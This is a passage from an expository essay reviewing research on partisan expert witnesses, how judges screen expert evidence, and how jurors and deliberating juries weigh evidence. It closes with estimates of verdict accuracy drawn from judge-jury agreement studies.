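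The experts didn't seem to notice their own bias. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, public-sector experts named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. A biased expert may be sincere, like the debaters who came to believe in their assigned side, so a cross-examiner looking for lies may find none.

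Later experiments have had less consistent results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous file on a suspected case of child sexual abuse in Germany. Participants acted as experts for the defence, for the alleged victim's lawyer or for the court, and rated the credibility of the accusation from 0 to 100. The average ratings were about 20 for the defence's experts, 27 for the alleged victim's and 28 for the court's, but the differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Allegiance did affect which evidence participants called most important, as the defence's experts chose significantly more evidence against the accusation than the alleged victim's experts did.

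Half the participants had used a structured method meant to prevent this bias. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each possible explanation, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose.

Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier attempts to induce allegiance with the same letters from opposing parties, only one of which succeeded. Allegiance may depend on how much room the evidence leaves for judgment. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a study that, despite the article's title, suggests the bias is more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed. If so, opposing experts are most likely to be biased in close cases, where juries most need their help.

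### How experts and lawyers choose each other

Assigning experts to sides isolates the effect of being hired, but in practice experts can turn down work. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whether they would evaluate defendants in capital cases for the prosecution, the defence or the court. About 68% would work for any of them, and 20% would work for none. Another 18 people, or 9%, would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse.

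On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those 18 averaged 2.0, compared with 3.3 for those willing to work for anyone. The psychologists who refused all capital cases averaged 2.7. Some strong opponents of the death penalty therefore seem to work only for the defence, while others refuse capital cases and leave them to colleagues who support it more.

Lawyers can also consult several experts and call only the most favourable one. Suppose each side consults three unbiased experts, whose scores for an offender vary only by chance. If the prosecution calls the expert with the highest score and the defence calls the one with the lowest, the two will differ by about 1.7 standard deviations on average. That is twice the largest difference in Murrie and colleagues' experiment. Jurors who hear only the two chosen experts can't tell how many others each lawyer consulted.

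### What judges check

American judges are responsible for keeping unreliable expert evidence from the jury. For decades, many asked only whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves whether the science was reliable and relevant. It suggested that they consider:

- whether the underlying theory is falsifiable;
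- whether other scientists have reviewed the research;
- how often the test gives wrong results;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

If a judge admitted bad science anyway, the court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions about the burden of proof to limit the damage. The psychologist Margaret Kovera, who has spent much of her career testing these expectations, reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

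Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case. The psychologist had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour toward women at work. Some judges read a sound version of her study. Others read a version that lacked a control group, had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or let the experimenters' expectations influence the result. The study's quality did not affect whether judges would admit the testimony. In a later experiment, judges were likely to admit intelligence test results whether or not the test was reliable.

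A judge who can't tell sound studies from flawed ones doesn't improve the evidence that reaches the jury. Suppose 70 of 100 proposed studies are sound, and the judge admits 60% of both the sound and the flawed ones. The jury hears fewer studies, but 70% of them are still sound.

In a real hearing, the opposing lawyer could point out the flaws. Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same materials, and 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. They also planned to challenge the sound study's validity as often as they challenged the flawed ones. A judge therefore learns little about a study's quality from a lawyer's objection.

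Judges sometimes let an expert testify but limit how strongly the expert can word a conclusion. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett and Scurich, 2020) tested such limits using an examiner who linked a bullet to the defendant's gun. Changes in wording did not affect verdicts, except that guilty verdicts fell when the examiner said only that he could not exclude the defendant's gun. Cross-examination made no difference. Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) later found that limiting examiners to the phrase "consistent with" was also ineffective.

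### What jurors go by

Jurors who can't follow the science may rely on the scientist's credentials instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this in *Complex Scientific Testimony* by showing 54 mock jurors a video of a trial. In it, two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused a man's illness. An expert with better credentials was more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

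Credentials may be a reasonable guide if distinguished experts will testify only for the side with the better science, but they are much less useful if either side can hire a distinguished expert. The result also comes from a small experiment, with only 13 or 14 people for each of the four combinations of complexity and credentials.

A much larger set of experiments found that credentials had little effect. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, gave 1,853 mock jurors a murder case based on a real one, in which an expert matched DNA from the victim's car door to the defendant. The expert had either a PhD or only a bachelor's degree. In the first two experiments, jurors thought the expert with the PhD had greater general expertise, but the degree did not significantly affect their verdicts. Their satisfaction with the explanation predicted verdicts much better.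 In the first experiment, each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.88.

This may not conflict with Cooper and colleagues' finding. Jurors in the first experiment rated the DNA explanation about 6 out of 7, so they may have felt they understood it well enough to ignore the credentials. The correlation also doesn't prove that a good explanation changes verdicts. The jurors in that experiment had read nearly identical testimony, and those who already thought the defendant guilty may have found it more satisfying for that reason. An explanation can also satisfy a juror without being correct.

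How much an expert knows may influence jurors even less. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched one of several five-minute videos of a hearing on whether a murderer should be executed. A forensic psychologist, who appeared either very knowledgeable or less so, testified that the man was likely to be violent again. The students noticed the difference, rating the psychologist's knowledge at 39.8 in the more knowledgeable version and 36.0 in the other, on a scale from 5 to 50. But the psychologist's knowledge had no significant effect on their estimates of the murderer's dangerousness or on the sentence they favoured.

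The students liked the more knowledgeable expert less, perhaps because that expert's script included the line "as far as I know I've never been wrong". Each student saw only one expert, and jurors who could compare two might care more about what each one knows.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) did have two experts disagree, in *Individual versus group decision making*. They used another case about PCBs, in which a worker blamed the chemicals for his colon cancer. One expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other described a study that found no link. One study was sound, while the other had no control group, gave the rats unrealistic doses and had not passed peer review. The worker's expert presented the sound study to half the mock jurors, and the company's expert presented it to the other half. The paper counts a verdict as accurate if it agrees with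 the sound study. This measures whether jurors can recognise better evidence, though in a real case the better evidence might still support the wrong verdict.

All the jurors heard lawyers cross-examine both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weak study. The 192 students then deliberated in 32 juries of six, and rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after.

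| Cross-examination of the weak expert | Strong expert, before and after | Weak expert, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, pay and frequency of testifying | 4.6, then 4.8 | 4.9, then 4.4 |
| The same, plus the flaws in the study | 4.5, then 5.1 | 4.5, then 3.5 |

Jurors who heard about the flaws trusted the strong expert more after deliberating and the weak one much less. They were also significantly more confident in the accurate verdict, although the raw averages differed by only about one point on a 22-point scale.

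Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth failed to agree within the half-hour limit, so about as many juries sided with the weak expert as with the strong one. About 80% of the jurors' comments about the experts were on the substance of the testimony. But juries that talked relatively more about credentials and pay were more likely to reach the accurate verdict, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Salerno and colleagues suggest that such comments helped jurors who already favoured the strong expert to persuade the rest.

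The experiment probably makes cross-examination look better than it is, because no lawyer attacked the strong study's methods. In a real trial, the other side's lawyer would probably attack them, and jurors would have to decide which criticisms were justified.

### Better judgment or just more doubt

An opposing expert might make jurors more *sensitive* to quality, so that they trust sound research more than flawed research, or more *sceptical* in general, so that they trust all expert evidence less. Researchers can't tell these effects apart by testing only flawed evidence, because jurors will reject more of it in either case.

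Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. The prosecution had no expert, an expert who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or one who criticised the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed the methods. Kovera argues that the disagreement made jurors doubt that scientists generally accepted the research, and that they then distrusted both experts.

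In *Battling to a draw*, Mitchell and Garrett (2021) tested the effect of defence experts who challenged fingerprint evidence. They gave each of 1,716 adults one of five versions of a robbery trial. The share who voted to convict is given in *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, the research centre that funded the study.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
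| Prosecution expert reports a match | 76% |
| Defence expert explains that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Defence expert finds this print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defence expert concludes that the print isn't the defendant's | 32% |

The match raised the conviction rate by 52 points. Explaining the general risk of error removed 18 of those points, and the expert who ruled out the defendant as the source of the print removed 44. The effect also depended on which mistake jurors thought was worse. When the defence expert called the print too poor to compare, jurors who thought false acquittals were worse put the chance of guilt at 69%, compared with 55% among those who thought false convictions were worse.

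These rebuttals were clearly powerful, but the experiment didn't vary whether the match was correct. The general warning applies equally to right and wrong matches, so it doesn't help jurors tell them apart. A second comparison of the prints can help, but only if defence experts challenge wrong matches more often than right ones. Adversarial allegiance makes that less likely, because a defence expert who leans toward the client may judge a good print too poor to compare.

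An opposing expert who undermines sound testimony as readily as unsound testimony does not help juries reach the truth. Suppose experts testify in 200 trials, and juries are right when they accept sound testimony or reject unsound testimony. With no opposing expert, they accept 80% of both kinds.

| What the jury hears | Sound testimony accepted | Unsound testimony accepted | Right if 150 of 200 are sound | Right if 100 are sound | Right if 50 are sound |
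|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80% | 80% | 130 | 100 | 70 |
| An opponent who makes jurors sceptical | 40% | 40% | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| An opponent who makes jurors sensitive | 70% | 40% | 135 | 130 | 125 |

General scepticism about expert evidence is helpful if most of the evidence is unsound, but harmful if most of it is sound. Journalists create a similar problem when they give a well-supported scientific view and its few critics equal time. The case for scepticism is stronger in criminal trials, because a wrongful conviction is usually considered worse than a wrongful acquittal, and because, as CSAFE notes, the public tends to think fingerprint experts are infallible. But a prosecution expert can also use scepticism to discredit sound evidence of innocence, as in Levett and Kovera's experiment.

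Some methods of criticism have made jurors more sensitive to flaws in scientific evidence. Levett, in the abstract of her dissertation *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, notes that people can learn to make more sophisticated judgments about scientific quality. In an experiment that Kovera describes, an opposing expert succeeded by using a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain why it undermined the conclusion. Well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, but it didn't help them recognise an unreliable psychological test or a study that didn't measure what it was supposed to.

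These results resemble the experiments with student advisers on maths problems, where arguments helped most on the easier ones. Perhaps jurors can recognise a flaw if someone can show them why it matters, but in more technical disputes they are left with two experts who contradict each other. Jurors could also learn some of the background before the experts testify. LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) found that a video about forensic science can help mock jurors evaluate such testimony.

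### Court-appointed experts and experts questioned together

If being hired by one side biases experts, the court could hire its own. Or it could keep the parties' experts but question them together, as some Australian courts do. This is called concurrent testimony or "hot tubbing", and the experts usually meet beforehand to write down where they agree and disagree.

*Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) compared traditional adversarial testimony with two alternatives, concurrent testimony and appointment by the court. Clinicians and advanced doctoral students evaluated whether a fictional defendant was criminally responsible. The researchers classified participants by whether their existing attitudes favoured the prosecution or the defence, then randomly assigned them to one of the three conditions. Those who testified concurrently first wrote a joint report.

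Concurrent testimony did not remove the bias. Across the types of testimony, prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did. This is more than twice the largest difference in Murrie and colleagues' experiment, but the figures measure different things because Murrie and colleagues assigned experts to sides regardless of their views, while Perillo and colleagues grouped them by views they already held. The larger figure therefore includes the effect of the kind of selection that Neal studied, and may be closer to what happens in court.

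The experts' views didn't converge as the case went on, and experts who testified together gave much the same testimony as those who testified separately. But only 48 of the original 93 participants remained by the time of the testimony, so the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of testifying together on the experts' judgments.

A court-appointed expert works for neither side but still has personal opinions. In Neal's survey, psychologists who would accept capital cases from anyone, including the court, supported the death penalty more than those who refused all such cases. If the court appoints only one expert, an expert with different views may never examine the case, and jurors might mistake one person's judgment for settled science. If the court appointed two or three experts independently, it would see how much they disagreed, without lawyers having picked the most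 extreme opinions.

Concurrent testimony may also have benefits that Perillo and colleagues didn't measure, because they studied the experts' opinions and testimony but not the accuracy of verdicts. Two biased experts could still help a judge or jury if one can explain, in front of the other, exactly which step of the analysis they disagree about. Researchers could test this by giving one expert a flawed study and the other a sound one, as Salerno and colleagues did, and comparing verdicts after joint and separate questioning.

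## How jurors weigh evidence and what deliberation adds

When the witnesses and lawyers have finished, each juror has to form an opinion from what may be days of testimony. The jurors then have to agree on a verdict. Either step could make a correct verdict more or less likely.

### Jurors build a story

Trials rarely present events in the order they happened. A pathologist may describe a stab wound before anyone mentions the quarrel that led to it. OnFiction's *Juries and stories* (2011) describes jurors as turning this disordered evidence into a story with causes and intentions.

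The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed this idea into a theory, the *story model*. *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1986) describes how jurors first arrange the evidence into a story, then compare it with the possible verdicts and choose the one it fits best. Hastie and Pennington say the model's distinctive assumption is that jurors base their decision on this summary, not on the original evidence.

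Two jurors can accept the same testimony and still disagree about the verdict. Suppose a man stabbed someone he had quarrelled with earlier that day. One juror may conclude that he went home to fetch the knife, which points to murder. Another may conclude that he always carried a knife and used it when the other man attacked him, which points to self-defence.

In a 1988 experiment, Pennington and Hastie tested whether a side does better when its story is easier to put together. They played a recording of a murder trial to 130 students. Everyone heard the same evidence, but they arranged each side's evidence either in the order the events happened or in the order witnesses might give it in court.

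| Prosecution's evidence | Defence's evidence | Chose murder |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Changing only the order of the evidence moved the share of people choosing murder by as much as 47 percentage points. When both sides used the same order, about 60% chose murder, whichever order it was, so a side gained by being easier to follow than its opponent. In a later experiment, people remembered the evidence equally well however easy the story was to construct, so memory probably doesn't explain the result.

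This experiment doesn't show that the clearer story is more likely to be true. A true account has an advantage if a false one must ignore some of the evidence, but a false account can be tidier because its inventor can leave out coincidences. The experiment may overstate the danger in court, where lawyers can tell their story in an opening statement even if their witnesses appear in an awkward order. Jurors interviewed in research reviewed by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001) said that opening statements gave them a framework for understanding the evidence.

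### How much the evidence matters

The same review concludes that verdicts in most criminal trials depend mainly on the strength of the evidence. In most of the mock trials that varied it, strong evidence raised the conviction rate by 24 to 70 percentage points. For example, adding an eyewitness who identified the defendant raised the rate from 0% to 24% in one experiment and from 23% to 93% in another.

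Real trials show a similar pattern. Plaintiffs won 85% of the civil cases in which judges rated the evidence as favouring them, 62% of those rated balanced and 37% of those rated as favouring the defence. Judges can misread evidence too, but in a study of 406 drunk-driving trials, a more objective measure, the defendant's blood-alcohol level, strongly predicted conviction.

Strong evidence can still support the wrong verdict. Gail Goodman and colleagues ran one of the few mock-trial studies in which the correct verdict was known. A man filmed children placing stickers on their clothes if he was "innocent", or on bare skin, such as their hands or toes, if he was "guilty". The children later testified in a real courtroom. The mock trials ended in conviction for 9% of the innocent defendants and 33% of the guilty ones. With equal numbers of each, 79% of convictions would be correct, but two-thirds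 of the guilty would not be convicted.

Facts that jurors should ignore also affect verdicts, though usually less. In one experiment, juries convicted 40 percentage points more often when they learned of the defendant's previous conviction. Damaging publicity before the trial had a weaker effect. Across 44 studies, its average correlation with judgments of guilt was 0.16. Experimenters usually study such influences in closely balanced cases, because strong evidence would outweigh their effect.

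That practice fits the *liberation hypothesis*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 proposal that unclear evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments. *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, a study of 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis, found that irrelevant factors mattered mainly when the prosecution had little hard evidence. A later field study, which Temple Law School summarises, found strong correlations between several outside factors and verdicts in ambiguous cases. Juries in that study also convicted more often when the prosecution offered more kinds of evidence, regardless of how strong that evidence seemed.

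Jurors are therefore most open to irrelevant influence in close cases, where good argument could also make the most difference.

### What a majority can add

Even if individual jurors often make mistakes, a group may do better. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single person. If n jurors vote independently, n is odd and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

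Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right.

| Number of jurors | Majority is right if each juror is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each juror is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A jury of 12 that tossed a coin after a 6–6 split would be right exactly as often as a jury of 11. Voting makes a jury more reliable than a single juror only if each juror is right more often than not. If each juror is usually wrong, a larger jury is generally more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

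The calculation also assumes that jurors make mistakes independently, but they all hear the same witnesses and lawyers. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 60% of trials, and each juror is right 80% of the time in those trials. In the other 40%, the evidence is misleading and each juror is right only 30% of the time. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 would be right in 99% of the first kind of trial but only 8% of the second, or 62% of all trials. With a thousand jurors, the figure would be 60%, no better than a single juror.

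The theorem has other limits. Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) point out in *Propagation of Individual Bias through Group Judgment* that later versions of it assume each person reasons about probabilities perfectly. The theorem also describes a vote, which combines opinions without letting anyone explain them. Jurors talk to each other as well as vote, so one who has noticed something important might persuade a mistaken majority.

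### The first ballot usually decides

In practice, such rescues seem uncommon. According to Devine and colleagues, the verdict most jurors favour at the start of deliberation becomes the final verdict about 90% of the time, in both real and mock juries.

Deliberation may still influence the verdict. Some juries discuss the evidence at length before they vote, so their first ballot already reflects some persuasion. In one set of mock juries, 28% voted immediately, 35% discussed the evidence first, and the rest mixed the two styles. Many juries also start with such a large majority that almost any method of reaching agreement would produce the same verdict.

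Still, the 90% figure limits how much deliberation after the first ballot can improve accuracy. Suppose the first majority is right in 80 of 100 trials, and deliberation overturns 10 of the majorities. The juries end up right in 90 trials if all 10 were wrong, but in only 70 if all 10 were right. If deliberation overturned right and wrong majorities at the same rate, it would reverse eight right ones and two wrong ones, leaving 74 trials right. Deliberation improves accuracy only if juries abandon wrong majorities much more readily than right ones.

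Juries tend to favour acquittal, which is not the same as favouring the truth. Across 12 studies, acquittal won 94% of the time when two-thirds of the jurors initially favoured it, while conviction won only 67% of the time with the same initial majority. Jurors who want to acquit can appeal to reasonable doubt whether or not the defendant is innocent. In juries of 12, a conviction becomes likely once about 10 jurors favour it at the start, and with eight or nine the result is close to a toss-up.

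This lean toward acquittal may be weaker in real courts. In two field studies, juries that were evenly split on the first ballot convicted 50% and 71% of the time, well above the usual rate for evenly split mock juries. But the studies included only 34 such juries in total.

### When one correct member is enough

Groups behave very differently when they solve reasoning problems. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. Many people choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

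Only 10% to 20% of people usually solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, on their own. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70% to 80% solved it. If the groups had simply adopted the majority's answer, discussion would have reduced the number of correct answers.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained such results by *demonstrability*, the degree to which people who did not find a correct answer can recognise it once someone explains it. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, list four conditions from his work with Alan Ellis:

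- the group members share a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic;
- they have enough information to find the right answer;
- those who haven't found it can recognise it when someone presents it;
- those who have found it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When all four conditions hold, a single correct member is often enough to bring the group to the right answer, a pattern known as "truth wins". When the conditions hold only partly, the correct member may need an ally. When there is no agreed way to tell which answer is correct, the majority usually prevails. Kerr and colleagues add that the shared system can itself be wrong, as it was when Galileo's inquisitors considered it plainly correct that everything revolved around the earth.

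Group members with the right answer might persuade the others with better arguments or only by sounding more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested these two explanations against each other in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. In one of their problems, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

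Among 87 Swiss students, 22% solved this problem alone and 63% were right after group discussion. In 11 groups, at least one member had started with the right answer and could justify it, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of those groups, a lone member convinced others who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, somebody with a wrong answer was more confident than anyone with the right one. The analysis left out another group, which had rejected a member's right answer, arguing that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

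People who read a single written argument, without any discussion, were also more likely to be persuaded if it was correct. Among people with a wrong answer to the Linda problem, 39% changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one. None of the 19 people who began with the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for the wrong one. The researchers then changed the problem so that "impossible to tell" became the right answer. The old argument now persuaded only one of 26 people, so its wording alone wasn't what had persuaded people before.

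Seeing that someone else has a different answer may not be enough to change a person's mind. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), discussion spread the right answer to a reasoning problem through large groups. When people could only show each other their answers, the right one spread little or not at all.

Groups are less likely to adopt the correct answer when people find the reasoning behind it hard to explain or recognise. Trouche and colleagues also gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups that contained a correct member adopted the right answer. On the third, about the profit from a series of trades, only 8 of 13 did, and confident members with wrong answers often prevailed.

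In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) asked Argentine students whether conclusions followed logically from short sets of premises. Discussion raised accuracy from 71% to 78% for arguments about factual matters and from 67% to 77% for arguments about abortion. They conclude that truth won in the factual discussions and the majority won in those about abortion. But when only one member had started with the right answer, groups answered correctly 27% of the time on factual arguments and 41% on abortion. Most of the correct group answers on factual arguments came from groups where several members had started with the right answer.

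Although logic has definite right answers, lone members who had the right answer often failed to persuade their groups. Many had probably guessed, since the students had only two options, and so had no good argument to offer. Groups also did particularly badly on factual arguments that reached believable conclusions by invalid steps. A member can't demonstrate the right answer to people who can't see the flaw in such an argument.

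### Facts that only one member knows

A group may miss an answer it would recognise as right because nobody mentions the fact that reveals it. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full information. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate, compared with 18% when the experimenters divided the information so that each member saw only some of the candidate's strengths.

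Dividing the facts among a group's members can mislead the group. Suppose Anna has eight strengths and Ben has four. Each of four members knows all of Ben's strengths but only two of Anna's that no other member knows. Everyone therefore starts with a list that favours Ben, although together they know twice as many strengths for Anna.

Discussion could correct this, but Kerr and colleagues note that members are less likely to mention facts that only they know. This is partly because a fact known to more people has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Members also have less reason to search for more facts if they already agree.

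Jurors are better placed than these groups because they all hear the same testimony, and an advocate can present every good point to all of them. But jurors notice and remember different things, so a detail that only one of them remembers can still go unmentioned during deliberation.

### When groups amplify a bias

Majority rule can enlarge small biases as well as small advantages for the truth. The table shows what happens when an irrelevant fact, such as the defendant's appearance, makes each juror 10 percentage points more likely to vote guilty. Each jury has 11 members and decides by majority. The inputs are invented, and the results are calculated from them.

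| Case against the defendant | Jurors who vote guilty, without and with the irrelevant fact | Juries that convict, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10%, then 20% | 0%, then 1% |
| Close | 50%, then 60% | 50%, then 75% |
| Strong | 80%, then 90% | 99%, then 100% |

Deliberation turns a 10-point bias into a 25-point one in the close case but almost removes the bias in the others, because few juries in those cases are near the point at which the majority changes. Kerr and colleagues use models like this to argue that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends on how close the case is and how the group reaches its decision.

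Several experiments fit the model. In one, an attractive appearance changed the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and by 18 among four-person juries. *Accentuation of Bias in Jury Decision-Making* studied 66 three-person mock juries and found that deliberation enlarged the advantage the prosecution gained by presenting its evidence in story order.

In an experiment by Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller (1978), deliberation seemed to remove a bias. Mock jurors initially thought the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer had behaved obnoxiously than if the prosecutor had. The difference disappeared after they deliberated for 10 minutes in juries of 12. Kaplan argued that jurors talk mostly about legitimate evidence, which dilutes their private biases. Kerr and colleagues point out that majority rule would produce the same result, because the evidence was either strong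 or weak rather than finely balanced.

A later experiment on pretrial publicity helps to distinguish between the explanations. Deliberation increased the effect of the publicity when the prosecution's case was moderately strong, and largely removed it only when the case was weak. The majority model predicts this pattern. If discussion generally diluted bias, it should have done so in close cases too. Kaplan could still be right, however, about juries in which nearly everyone recognises a fact as irrelevant.

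### Whether truth or the majority wins

The two patterns differ most when few people start out right. The next table shows how often the group would reach the right answer, again assuming 11 independent members.

| Members who start out right, on average | One correct member is enough | Two are needed | The majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 68% | 1% |
| 40% | 99.6% | 97% | 25% |
| 60% | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 75% |

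Jurors who are right are more likely to persuade the others if they can show them why. A juror who notices that a time-stamped receipt puts the defendant across town can show everyone the receipt. But if a juror correctly senses that a witness is lying, there may be nothing similar to show, and if most of the others believed the witness, they will probably prevail. In some trials, the jury may have to combine a fact it can check with an impression it can't.

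Researchers could find out which pattern is more common in jury rooms by comparing how often right and wrong minorities of the same size persuade the majority. If three jurors out of 12 persuade the rest more often when they are right, deliberation gives the correct verdict an advantage beyond its initial votes. The comparison would have to separate minorities that favour acquittal from those that favour conviction, because acquittal has an advantage of its own. Researchers could use mock trials of staged events, such as Goodman and colleagues' trials about stickers, but not court records, which seldom show which verdicts were right.

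## How often verdicts are correct

Courts seldom find out whether a verdict was right, but researchers can estimate bounds on how often verdicts are wrong. Some compare each jury's verdict with the verdict the judge at the same trial would have given. Others look for innocent people among those already convicted.

### When judge and jury watch the same trial

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided the jury trials they presided over. Their results, published in 1966, covered 3,576 trials and 555 judges. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated the comparison with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. They had verdicts from both judge and jury in 290 trials, and in another 28 the jury could not agree.

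In the later study, the judges were supposed to record their own verdicts while the jury was still deliberating, so that the jury's decision could not influence them. But the judges' verdicts had no consequences, so they may have taken less care than they would have in deciding a real case.

| Trials in which the jury reached a verdict | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 66% | 64% |
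| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 18% | 18% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 2% | 6% |

When the judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. This was less true in the later study, where juries convicted 30% of the defendants the judge would have acquitted, compared with 14% in the 1950s.

Judges and jurors in the later study also rated the evidence on a seven-point scale, from strongly favouring the defence to strongly favouring the prosecution. The table groups the ratings into three levels.

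| Case for the prosecution | Judges would convict | Juries convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, according to the judge | 27% | 46% |
| Medium, according to the judge | 78% | 61% |
| Strong, according to the judge | 99% | 87% |
| Weak, according to the jury | 41% | 17% |
| Medium, according to the jury | 79% | 61% |
| Strong, according to the jury | 97% | 98% |

When the evidence was of middling strength, judges were more willing than juries to convict, no matter who rated the evidence. When it was weak or strong, the pattern depended on whose ratings were used, probably because people tend to rate the evidence in line with their own verdict. Only about one case in ten counted as weak on either rating.

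Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges convict on less evidence than juries require. Complexity did not explain the disagreements between judges and juries. They agreed in 78% of the cases that judges considered legally simple and 72% of those that judges considered legally complex, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Sympathy or a different view of the evidence

When a jury disagreed with the judge, Kalven and Zeisel relied on the judge to explain why. From these explanations, they attributed 54% of the disagreements to different views of the evidence and 40% to jurors' feelings about the defendant or the law. Their liberation hypothesis is that close evidence frees jurors to follow those feelings.

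Judges may not understand juries very well, though. In the later study, they predicted the jury's verdict correctly 81% of the time, but always predicting a conviction would have been right 70% of the time. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) instead used jurors' own reports from 289 of those trials.

Juries that acquitted when the judge would have convicted reported slightly less sympathy and concern for the defendant than juries that convicted with the judge's agreement (3.0 compared with 3.3 on a seven-point scale). This is evidence against sympathy as the cause of those acquittals. Juries that thought the law unfair were more likely to acquit when the judge would have convicted, but this effect was no longer significant after controlling for how close the jury thought the case was.

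A clean criminal record was the most consistent predictor of a jury acquitting when the judge would have convicted. This happened in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record, compared with 13.5% where the defendant had one. It was also about twice as common when the defence called a witness other than the defendant. Farrell and Givelber conclude that juries and judges weigh the same evidence differently.

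Their study weakens the liberation hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Jurors may not recognise their own sympathy, or may feel it most for someone they are about to send to prison. A clean record could both make jurors sympathetic and count as evidence of innocence. Neither explanation shows whether the judge or the jury was right when they disagreed.

### From agreement to accuracy

Spencer used the agreement rate to estimate how often juries are right. If judge and jury are each right with probability p and err independently, their agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.77 and taking the higher of the two solutions gives

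p = (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.87.

In 100 trials, the judge and jury would both be right in about 75, both be wrong in about 2, and disagree in the other 23. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 89% for the trials in the 1950s.

A slightly weaker limit requires no assumption about independence. Whenever judge and jury disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree in 23 trials out of 100, there are 23 errors. Even if the two share those errors equally, each is wrong in at least 11.5 trials, so the less accurate of the two can't be right more than 88.5% of the time.

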